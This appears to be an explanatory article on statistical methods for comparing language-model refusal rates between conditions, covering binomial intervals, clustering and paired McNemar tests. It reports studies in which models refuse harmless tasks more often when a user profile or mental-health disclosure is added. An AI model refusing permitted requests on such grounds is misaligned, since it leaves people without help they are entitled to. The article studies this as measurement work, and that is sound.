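# Statistical power and clustered errors when comparing refusal rates between conditions

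## The data and the question in a refusal comparison

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude refuse some user requests. A refusal may be a flat apology or a polite change of subject. Many of the refused requests are borderline, such as questions about medicines, locks or weapons that one person asks out of curiosity and another to do harm. Chat services increasingly give the model information about the user along with the request, such as a short biography or memories from earlier conversations. The response can depend on this information, so two people who send the same request may not get the same help.

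Researchers study this by sending the same requests with different user information and counting the refusals. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, put biographies before sensitive requests to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model refused requests for censored information more often when the biography described a woman than when it described a man. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave newer models 176 multi-step tasks with no biography, with a bland one (a project coordinator who likes films), and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." On harmless versions of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8%, 38.1% and 46.0%, respectively, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 11.4%, 13.1% and 15.9%. The increase from 11.4% to 13.1% is only three tasks out of 176, so a reader needs a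 way to judge whether it is more than chance variation in a single run.

### The table of responses

All studies of this kind collect data with much the same structure. The researchers choose R requests and P profiles, where a profile is the user information that comes before a request. They send every request once with each profile and once with none, which is the anonymous condition. Because a model can respond differently to identical input, they may repeat each combination K times, and each repetition yields one sample. This gives R × (P + 1) × K responses, each labeled "refused" or "answered". We assume throughout that the labels are correct.

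Here is an invented case with four requests, two profiles and three samples, where 1 means a refusal and 0 means an answer.

| Request | Anonymous | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix? | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| How do pickpockets choose their victims? | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Write a fake doctor's note for my employer. | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
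| How much paracetamol is too much? | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |

The refusal rate of a condition is the share of ones in its column, which is 4 of 12 when anonymous and 6 of 12 with Profile 1. Each cell also has a refusal propensity, the probability that the model refuses this request in this condition, which we cannot observe directly. The model refused the pickpocket question in one of three anonymous samples, which fits a propensity of 10% about as well as one of 60%.

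The running example is a larger invented data set of 800 borderline requests, with one profile and one sample per condition, giving 1,600 responses.

| | Refused with the profile | Answered with the profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when anonymous | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Answered when anonymous | 48 | 592 | 640 |
| Total | 184 | 616 | 800 |

The model refuses 160 requests (20%) when the user is anonymous and 184 (23%) with the profile, a difference of 3 percentage points. The two conditions agree on 728 of the requests. Of the other 72, the discordant pairs, the model refuses 48 only with the profile and 24 only when the user is anonymous. Paired tests make use of the fact that the whole difference comes from these discordant pairs.

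### Where the variation comes from

If the researchers had run the study again, they would probably not have got exactly 3 points. How much the figure would change depends on which parts of the study they redid from scratch.

A model's response to a prompt can change from refusal to compliance even when researchers change nothing and only draw new samples. A model normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times each at every temperature setting, and each response was labeled refuse, partial or comply. At temperature 1.0, between 12% and 24% of the prompts, depending on the model, did not get the same label all five times. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of the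 prompts changed label. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the model that assigned the labels.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) shows how such flips affect an average, though for coding tasks rather than refusals. An agent attempted 48 tasks twice under identical conditions. It solved 25 the first time and 28 the second, and 9 tasks changed outcome. So with 48 tasks, a gap of 6 percentage points can appear by chance. With 800 requests, chance gaps are smaller but still occur.

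Refusal rates also depend on the choice of requests. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 models to take on one of 15 personas and classify short texts. (These personas describe the model's role, whereas a profile describes the user.) The average refusal rate was 1.4% when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 14.7% when it was to rate how offensive a text is. Li and colleagues deliberately kept only requests that the model refused for at least one, but not all, of 22 trial personas. This is a sensible way to find requests where user information could change whether the model refuses, but the resulting refusal rates describe borderline requests. A random sample of what people ask would probably show smaller differences.

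The choice of profiles also affects the comparison. In Yildirim's figures for Opus 4.5, the bland biography alone accounted for more than half of the 18-point rise between no biography and the mental-health disclosure. Comparing one profile with the anonymous condition therefore mixes the effect of what the profile reveals with the effect of having any profile. A single profile can also shift a group's average. Li and colleagues wrote five biographies for each identity and measured how closely the refusals for each biography resembled those for declared conservatives. On this measure, one of the five Latino biographies, that of a Cuban-American, was far from the other four.

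Finally, the same profile can be worded in many ways. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two sets of Black biographies from one instruction, and did the same for White biographies. For requests for censored information, refusals differed significantly between sets that described the same identity, so a gap between one Black set and one White set might partly reflect the particular biographies. They found no such differences for political requests.

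Two other studies suggest that wording should be treated as a separate source of variation, although neither measures refusals. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), four models answered factual and arithmetic questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. Answers to different wordings generally disagreed more than repeated answers to the same wording. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examined decisions on complaints after two language models had rewritten each complaint in the voices of several personas. For one decision system, persona effects that were consistent across both sets of rewrites explained an estimated 1.6% of the variance among versions of a complaint. The choice of rewriting model explained 47%, and particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriter explained another 39%. Most of that 39% is probably due to wording, but some could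 be persona effects that appear with only one rewriter. A study with a single version per persona could not have separated persona effects from wording effects.

### Three questions about the same 3 points

"The model refuses this user more often" can mean at least three things. It may cover only these 800 requests and this profile. It may cover requests of this kind, including untested ones. Or it may cover new requests from people with other profiles, as when someone concludes that models refuse users who disclose an illness.

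All three claims start from the same estimate of 3 points. They differ in what a repeat of the study would have to draw again, and so in the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it estimates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the score on a question into the average the model would reach on it over endless repetition and a random deviation in the sample at hand. In a refusal study, that average is the refusal propensity. The questions count as draws from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions.

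The same idea applies to differences. If a request has propensity p under the profile and q when anonymous, the difference between one sample of each has a sampling variance of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The table below averages this variance over the requests. The request variance is the variance of the true difference p − q across requests. The profile variance is the variance across profiles of the average difference over all requests. The standard error is the square root of the variance in the last column.

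| The claim covers | Drawn again in a repetition | Variance of the estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| These requests, this profile | Samples | sampling variance / (R × K) |
| New requests, this profile | Samples and requests | request variance / R + sampling variance / (R × K) |
| New requests, new profiles | Samples, requests and profiles | profile variance / P + terms that shrink as R grows |

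Two extreme cases illustrate the first two rows. Suppose first that each of the 800 requests would always get the same response it got in each condition. The sampling variance is then zero, and the 3-point difference is exact for these requests, since every rerun would give 160 against 184. But another 800 requests would contain a different number that go against the profile, so the standard error for new requests is well above zero. In the second case, the profile adds exactly 3 points to the propensity of every request. The request variance is then zero, a new set of requests would have the same true difference, and the two standard errors are equal. We can't tell from the running example which case is closer to the truth, because separating the two variances requires repeated samples and it has only one per condition for each request.

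Adding more requests does not reduce the profile variance. If true differences vary between profiles with a standard deviation of 2 points, a study of one profile has a standard error of at least 2 points for a claim about profiles in general, whether it uses 800 requests or 80,000. Four profiles lower this minimum to 1 point, and sixteen lower it to half a point. A study with a single profile also cannot estimate the profile variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same problem in simulations that left out variation from prompt wording and the grading model. The more test items a simulated study had, the less often its nominal 95% interval contained the true value, because the interval narrowed while the omitted error stayed the same.

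The right claim depends on the study's purpose. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "prediction noise", which comes from the samples, from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, and argues that considering prediction noise alone is enough only when the goal is to measure performance on those specific questions. Wang's example is a driving theory test whose questions are public. The same applies to a company that audits a fixed list of customer questions. In most refusal studies, however, the requests stand in for a whole class of requests. For this reason, Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random, but treats the model as fixed because researchers usually pick it on purpose.

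Profiles can be treated as fixed or random. If a service uses only three standard profiles, they are fixed. If five biographies stand for women or for people with an illness, they are random, because they are a sample of the biographies that could have been written. Psychologists face the same choice with participants and test materials. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends treating both as random when a claim should hold for new participants and new stimuli. Multilevel models allow the same treatment of profiles and requests.

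Authors can also limit their claims to the personas they tested, as Li and colleagues do. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that each of its two personas sharply reduced refusals, but says the finding covers these two and "not personas in general". That seems right for a study with a handful of profiles, even if the narrower claim is less striking.

### The vocabulary of testing

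A test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference is zero. This hypothesis depends on which requests the claim covers, because the true difference can be zero for these 800 requests but not on average for all requests of this kind, or the reverse.

The p-value measures how well the data fit the null hypothesis. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. The test statistic is often the difference divided by its standard error, so the same 3-point difference gives a larger p-value when the standard error is larger. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is at most 0.05, a cut-off they should fix before seeing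 the data.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of differences around the estimate, built by a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated studies if its assumptions held. Those assumptions include what counts as random. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions, which has wider intervals. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the broader population, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary.

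A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true. With a cut-off of 0.05, it happens in about 5% of tests where the null hypothesis is true, if the other assumptions hold. A false negative is a non-significant result when a difference exists. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative for a difference of a stated size. If a profile raises refusals by 3 percentage points and a study has 80% power for that difference, one such study in five will not produce a significant result.

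## Binomial uncertainty in one refusal rate and in two independent rates

The simplest case is a single condition. In the running example, the model refused 160 of 800 requests (20%) when the user was anonymous. How far might this rate be from the refusal rate over all requests of this kind?

Call that true rate p. The response to a randomly drawn request counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent responses add up, so the number of refusals among n responses has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n, to turn it into a rate, divides the variance by n². The standard error of the rate is therefore

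√( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, researchers use the observed rate, p̂, instead. For 160 refusals in 800 requests, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 800) = 0.0141, or 1.4 percentage points. For the 184 refusals with the profile, it is 1.5 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

The usual 95% interval, called the Wald or normal interval, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed rate to 1.96 above it. This works because the average of many independent draws approximately follows a normal distribution (the central limit theorem), and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For the anonymous condition, the interval is 17.2% to 22.8%.

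### Why the Wald interval fails near 0% and 100%

Many refusal rates are close to 0% or 100%, because models answer nearly all harmless requests and refuse nearly all blatantly harmful ones. If a model refuses 0 of 100 requests, the estimated standard error is zero and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the rate were known exactly. If it refuses 1 of 100, the interval runs from −1% to 3%, even though a rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in real results from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

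If the true rate is 1%, a study of 100 requests has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of producing no refusals, and the interval then excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore has a coverage of only about 63%, meaning that it contains the true rate in about 63% of studies. The standard error depends on p̂, so it is too small when the count happens to be low.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, measured confidence interval coverage in simulations with 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%. The rates described how often a text classifier is right, but the arithmetic is the same for refusals. With fewer than 50 observations and a high true rate, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

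### The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but uses a better standard error. It contains every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the candidate p and not from p̂. Solving this condition for p means solving a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits (with z = 1.96):

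[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is centered on the refusal rate you would get by adding about four imaginary responses to the sample, two refusals and two answers. This pulls the center slightly toward 50%. With 0 refusals in 100 responses, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/103.84, or 3.7%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal approximation and uses exact binomial probabilities. If x is the observed number of refusals, its limits are the rates that satisfy

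- lower limit: probability of x or more refusals = 2.5%
- upper limit: probability of x or fewer refusals = 2.5%

Software computes the 95% Clopper–Pearson limits for x refusals in n requests as quantiles of the beta distribution. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). When x is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which is 3.6% for 100 requests.

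| Refusals | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 160 of 800 | 17.2% to 22.8% | 17.4% to 22.9% | 17.3% to 22.9% |

The choice of interval method hardly matters for the running example, but it matters a great deal when the refusal rate is near zero. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually somewhat wider than necessary. In Anglin's simulations, the Wilson interval was slightly narrower and had coverage close to 95%.

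When there are zero refusals, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 3% for 100 requests. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is lower than Clopper-Pearson's because the rule puts the whole 5% error on one side. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other significance levels. At 1%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

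Medical researchers use the rule of three when nobody in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the study looked for them. Refusal counts also depend on the detection method. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared two labeling methods on 150 biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, and a search for typical refusal phrases missed four hedged refusals that a panel of AI judges caught.

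The bootstrap, another popular method, has the same weakness as the Wald interval when the refusal rate is near 0% or 100%. It draws n requests from the data with replacement, computes the refusal rate, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to four open models in English and in Somali. Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 English prompts, so all 10,000 bootstrap samples also had a refusal rate of 100% and the interval had no width. For these two results, Dahir instead reported the Wilson interval, which runs from 96% to 100%.

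Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow when they do not collapse. Llama refused 7 of the Somali prompts (most of its other Somali responses were incoherent or off topic). Dahir gives a bootstrap interval of 3% to 12% for this refusal rate, while the Wilson interval would be 3.4% to 13.7%. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which studies how well AI systems find errors in code and research, checked its own bootstrap intervals by simulation. At a true rate of 3%, the nominal 95% interval for one group of tasks contained the true rate in about 80% of simulations.

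### Two rates measured on different requests

Suppose now that the two conditions used different requests, or that only the two published rates are available. If the rates are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

√( p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂ )

This calculation treats the 23% and the 20% in the running example as if they came from two separate sets of 800 requests. The standard error is √(0.000221 + 0.000200) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points. The difference of 3 points is z = 3/2.05 = 1.46 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.14. The 95% interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0 points. On this analysis, the data are consistent with a profile that makes no difference or one that adds 7 points.

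Two rates can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap by eye is too strict a test. The Wald intervals in the running example extend 2.8 and 2.9 points from their rates, so they would overlap until the difference reached 5.7 points. But a difference of 4.0 points would already be significant, because the standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is smaller than their sum.

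The same formula applies to Yildirim's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's three extra refusals with the bland biography amount to a difference of 1.7 points with a standard error of 3.5, which chance could easily produce. Claude Opus 4.5's refusal rate rises 18 points from no biography to the mental-health disclosure, which is 3.6 times the standard error.

The Wald interval for a difference inherits the weakness of the one for a single rate. Newcombe's interval, published in 1998, repairs it by building on the two Wilson intervals. With d for the observed difference p̂₁ − p̂₂, and l and u for the lower and upper Wilson limits of each rate, its limits are

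- lower: d − √( (p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)² )
- upper: d + √( (u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)² )

The difference is smallest when the first rate is near its lower limit and the second is near its upper limit, so the distances from the estimated rates to those limits determine the lower end of the interval. In the running example, Newcombe's interval is again −1.0 to 7.0 points. The methods disagree when a model refuses 4 of 100 requests with a profile and 0 of 100 other requests without one. The Wald interval is then 0.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero, so a researcher using it would report a significant effect. Newcombe's interval is −0.4 to 9.8 points, which includes zero.

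In most refusal studies, as in the running example, both conditions use the same requests, so the two rates are not independent. A paired analysis then usually gives a smaller standard error. Miller recommends the unpaired analysis only where pairing is impractical, for example when two teams have published their rates separately.

### What counts as one observation

The binomial formula holds if the responses are independent and each has the same probability of being a refusal. Requests differ in their refusal propensity, but the formula still holds with one sample per request if the requests are random draws from a larger population, because each has the same probability p of ending in a refusal before it is drawn. The variance p(1 − p) includes both the variation in propensity between requests and the randomness of sampling each response. For a claim about these 800 requests only, the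 binomial standard error is too large if their propensities differ.

Independence is harder to achieve. If some of the 800 requests are rewordings of one another, a model will tend to refuse all versions of a request or answer all of them. The true standard error is then larger than the formula gives, and how much larger depends on the design effect.

Repeated samples of one request are an extreme case of such a group. Suppose again that every request always gets the same response. Sending each of the 800 requests ten times yields 8,000 responses and 1,600 refusals, and the formula with n = 8,000 gives a standard error of 0.45 points instead of 1.4. But nine tenths of the responses are copies that add no information about other requests.

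The variance of one refusal rate, like that of a difference, has two parts: the variance of propensities divided by R, and the average sampling variance divided by R × K. Pooling all the responses divides both variances by R × K, although repeated samples reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, propensities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance of propensities is 1/12 and the average sampling variance of a single response is 1/6. Ten samples per request reduce the total variance by 60%, while the pooled formula implies a reduction of 90%. No number of samples per request could reduce it by more than two thirds.

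The remedy is to average the K samples of each request and treat the R averages as the data. The standard error is √(s²/R), where s² is the variance of these averages, with R − 1 in the denominator. In the small table of four requests and three samples, the anonymous averages are 0, 1/3, 1 and 0. Their standard error is 24 points, whereas pooling the 12 responses gives 14 points. Four requests are far too few for a real study, but the example shows how much pooling can understate the standard error.

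As a check in RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse, sending each prompt five times. Seven models each refused all 75 times, and the paper reports a Wilson interval of 95.1% to 100% for each. That interval is reasonable for these 15 prompts. For similar untested prompts, the sample size is 15, which gives a Wilson interval of 80% to 100%.

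*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses the more cautious method. It had 670 responses to 52 prompts, but only the overall rates were still available, so it could not compute averages per prompt. It instead calculated its Wilson intervals as if there were 52 observations, which makes the standard error 3.6 times as large as with 670. This is probably somewhat too large, since repeated samples add some information, but overestimating the standard error is safer than underestimating it.

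### The dispute over small evaluations

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem for language model evaluations in general, and the bootstrap only when the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Bowyer and colleagues object that many evaluations are too small for standard errors based on the theorem. Specialized benchmarks are expensive to write and often have only tens or hundreds of questions, and large benchmarks are often split into small subtasks.

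A simulation tested the methods on 100 true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1, with 200 data sets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Both this interval and the bootstrap did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval came close to the stated coverage at every size.

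The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues propose starts from a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the data arrive. After x refusals in n requests, the rate has a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 0 refusals in 100, this is 0.03% to 3.6%. To compare two independent rates, the researcher draws a few thousand values from each distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. In the simulations, this interval had good coverage at all sample sizes, while coverage of the interval based on the central limit theorem was far too low in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that Newcombe's interval also performs better than the one based on the central limit theorem, but find it harder to implement.

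The uniform prior can be criticized as arbitrary, since nobody expects a harmless request to be refused half the time. Bowyer and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatched prior by simulating rates that clustered around particular values while keeping the prior uniform. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the excess width shrank quickly as the samples grew.

Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than the title *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* suggests. Both want error bars on every result, and neither recommends the bootstrap for a simple rate. Miller's argument is for evaluations with many questions, although one of the worked examples has only 164. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for thousands of questions but decline to name a size at which it becomes safe. They argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse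 in large samples. This seems right for a single refusal rate, since the Wilson interval needs only one line of code.

A threshold based only on the number of requests would also mislead, because the number of refusals matters too. The 92.5% is an average over all true rates, including many near 50%, where the normal approximation works well. If the true refusal rate is 0.1%, even a study with 800 requests finds no refusals 45% of the time, and its Wald interval then has zero width.

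The most recent simulations, in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), compared methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals at these sizes. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

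## Paired tests on the same requests

The unpaired standard error of 2.05 points ignores the fact that both conditions in the running example used the same 800 requests.

Models refuse some requests much more often than others. A model may refuse to write a fake doctor's note for almost anyone, but tell almost anyone which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If each condition had its own requests, one condition could by chance get more of the requests the model usually refuses, and its refusal rate would be higher even if the profile had no effect. When both conditions use the same requests, a request the model usually refuses raises both rates, and most of its effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

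### How much pairing helps

The variance of a difference between two related quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two vary together. In the running example, the model refused 136 requests (17%) in both conditions. If the two responses to a request had nothing to do with each other, we would expect only 20% × 23% = 4.6%. The covariance is the gap between these shares, 0.170 − 0.046 = 0.124, and the variance of the difference for a single request is

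0.160 + 0.177 − 2 × 0.124 = 0.089

Dividing by 800 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.06 points, about half the unpaired figure. The difference is now 2.8 standard errors from zero instead of 1.5. A study with separate requests for each condition would need about 3,000 requests per condition to be as precise.

Miller shows that the gain from pairing comes entirely from the covariance of the underlying averages, which here are the refusal propensities. The random parts of two separate samples are independent, so they don't cancel. Pairing therefore removes variation in how likely requests are to be refused, but not the randomness of the responses. If all requests had the same propensity, pairing would not help.

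### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no data in 1947. It starts from the two-by-two table, here with a letter for each count.

| | Refused with the profile | Answered with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Refused when anonymous | a = 136 | c = 24 |
| Answered when anonymous | b = 48 | d = 592 |

The refusal rate with the profile is (a + b)/R, where R is the number of requests, and the anonymous rate is (a + c)/R. The difference is (b − c)/R, because a cancels. So the two true rates are equal exactly when a request is as likely to flip from answer to refusal as from refusal to answer.

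Under the null hypothesis, then, each of the b + c flips is like the toss of a fair coin. The count b has a binomial distribution with mean (b + c)/2 and variance (b + c)/4. Subtracting the mean from b and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The square of z, (b − c)²/(b + c), approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the running example it is 24²/72 = 8.0, which gives a p-value of 0.005, compared with 0.14 from the unpaired test on the same responses.

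### Four versions of the p-value

The chi-square version approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. An older variant applies a continuity correction, subtracting 1 from the absolute difference between b and c before squaring.

The exact version adds up the binomial probabilities of all splits at least as lopsided as the observed one, in both directions. For 72 fair coin flips, the probability of 24 or fewer heads is 0.0032, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0063. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. The probability of exactly 24 heads is 0.0017, so the mid-p value is 0.0063 − 0.0017 = 0.0046.

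All four versions lead to the same conclusion in the running example, but they can disagree when there are fewer flips. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) shows this with two medical studies. One measured the airways of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. The other recorded whether 161 myeloma patients were in complete response before and after further treatment. The last column of the table is an invented case with four flips, all in the same direction.

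| Version | 48 against 24 | 16 against 6 (161 patients) | 7 against 1 (21 children) | 4 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.0047 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.0067 | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.134 |
| Exact | 0.0063 | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| Mid-p | 0.0046 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.063 |

The usual advice is to use the exact test for small samples, because it guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%. Fagerland and colleagues argue that it is too conservative. They calculated the tests' false positive rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test averaged only 2.0% and never went above 3.7%. The chi-square test averaged 4.3% and went over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never above 5.4%. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, although it isn't guaranteed to.

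A test needs more data when its false positive rate is below the level allowed. To detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, the chi-square test needed 42 pairs on average, the mid-p test 43, the exact test 49 and the continuity-corrected test 50. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test in all situations and advise against ever reporting the exact or the continuity-corrected test.

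*Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, follows this advice in part. It uses the mid-p test below 20 discordant pairs and the chi-square test otherwise. The mid-p test is a sensible default for refusal studies because it needs only one more subtraction than the exact test and no cut-off for switching between tests. Several recent studies of language models use the exact test instead, which rarely changes a conclusion when there are hundreds of discordant pairs.

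### The size of the difference

McNemar's test uses only the flips. If the researchers added 8,000 harmless requests that the model always answers, b and c would stay at 48 and 24 and the p-value would still be 0.005, but the difference in refusal rates would shrink from 3 points to 0.3. A reader therefore can't judge from the p-value alone how much the profile matters.

To get an interval, give each request a score of +1 if the model refused only with the profile, −1 if it refused only when anonymous, and 0 otherwise. The mean score is the difference in refusal rates, and its standard error is

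√( b + c − (b − c)²/R ) / R

In the running example, the standard error is again 1.06 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. McNemar's test is almost the same calculation, but it drops the term (b − c)²/R because that term reflects only noise if the true difference is zero. This leaves a standard error of √(b + c)/R. Dividing the difference by it gives McNemar's z of 2.83, compared with 2.84 from the full formula.

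This textbook interval has the same flaw as the Wald interval for a single rate. If no request flips, its width is zero. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence test and confidence interval for the difference in proportions*, repairs it in the same way that Wilson's interval repairs Wald's, by recalculating the standard error for every candidate difference. Tango's interval contains every difference δ that satisfies

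| b − c − Rδ | / √( R(u + v − δ²) ) ≤ 1.96

Here u and v are the most likely probabilities of the two kinds of flip, given the data and the condition that u − v = δ. The value of v is the larger solution of

2R v² − [ b + c − (2R − b + c)δ ] v − cδ(1 − δ) = 0

Software searches for the two values of δ at which the ratio is exactly 1.96. R Documentation's *Tango's score confidence interval for a difference of proportions with matched pairs* describes a function that needs only b, c, the number of pairs and the confidence level.

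For the running example, Tango's interval is 0.9 to 5.2 points, close to the textbook interval. When δ is zero, the ratio reduces to McNemar's z, so the interval excludes zero whenever the chi-square version is significant at 5%. A study that reports Tango's interval alongside the exact test can therefore have results that seem contradictory. For example, with 4 flips in one direction and none in the other among 100 requests, the interval is 0.2 to 9.8 points, but the exact p-value is 0.125.

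If no request flips, the interval extends z²/(R + z²) on either side of zero, which is 3.7 points for 100 requests and 0.5 points for 800. In Tango's simulations, the method came closer to its stated coverage than four earlier methods did.

### Discordant counts from a refusal study

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested whether tools make models worse at refusing harmful requests. They sent requests with images to 11 models, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in or reading text in an image. Each model received the same requests in both conditions, from three sets of 1,680 to 4,016 image-and-text pairs. This gave 33 McNemar tests. In every test, more requests went from refusal to failure when tools were added than from failure to refusal, and the p-value was below 0.05.

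The strength of the evidence varies widely. On the largest set, HoliSafe, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only without tools and 96 only with them, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. On VLSBench, Kimi-K2.5 refused 236 only without tools and 192 only with them, which gives a p-value of 0.038. The published p-values match the exact test; the chi-square version gives 0.033 for Kimi. Kimi's decision changed between conditions on 19% of requests and Claude's on only 8%, but Kimi's changes in the two directions nearly balanced out. The textbook interval for the increase in failures is 2.4 to 4.2 points for Claude and 0.2 to 3.8 points for Kimi.

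Publishing b and c also lets readers check the results, because (b − c)/R should equal the difference between the two published rates, and in comparisons of refusal rates it often doesn't.

| Model and request set | b against c | Increase in failures according to the counts | Increase according to the published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, HoliSafe | 228 against 96 | 3.3 points | 3.7 points |
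| Kimi-K2.5, VLSBench | 236 against 192 | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4, VLSBench | 201 against 141 | 2.7 points | 0.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL, VLSBench | 324 against 224 | 4.5 points | 16.0 points |

The counts and the rates may come from different runs or different subsets of the requests. Both show more failures with tools in every case, so the direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size for a particular model is much less certain.

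### Testing whether a model has got worse

Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure, based on McNemar's test, for checking whether the compressed model is worse. The paper uses right and wrong answers to benchmark questions, but the method also works for refusals.

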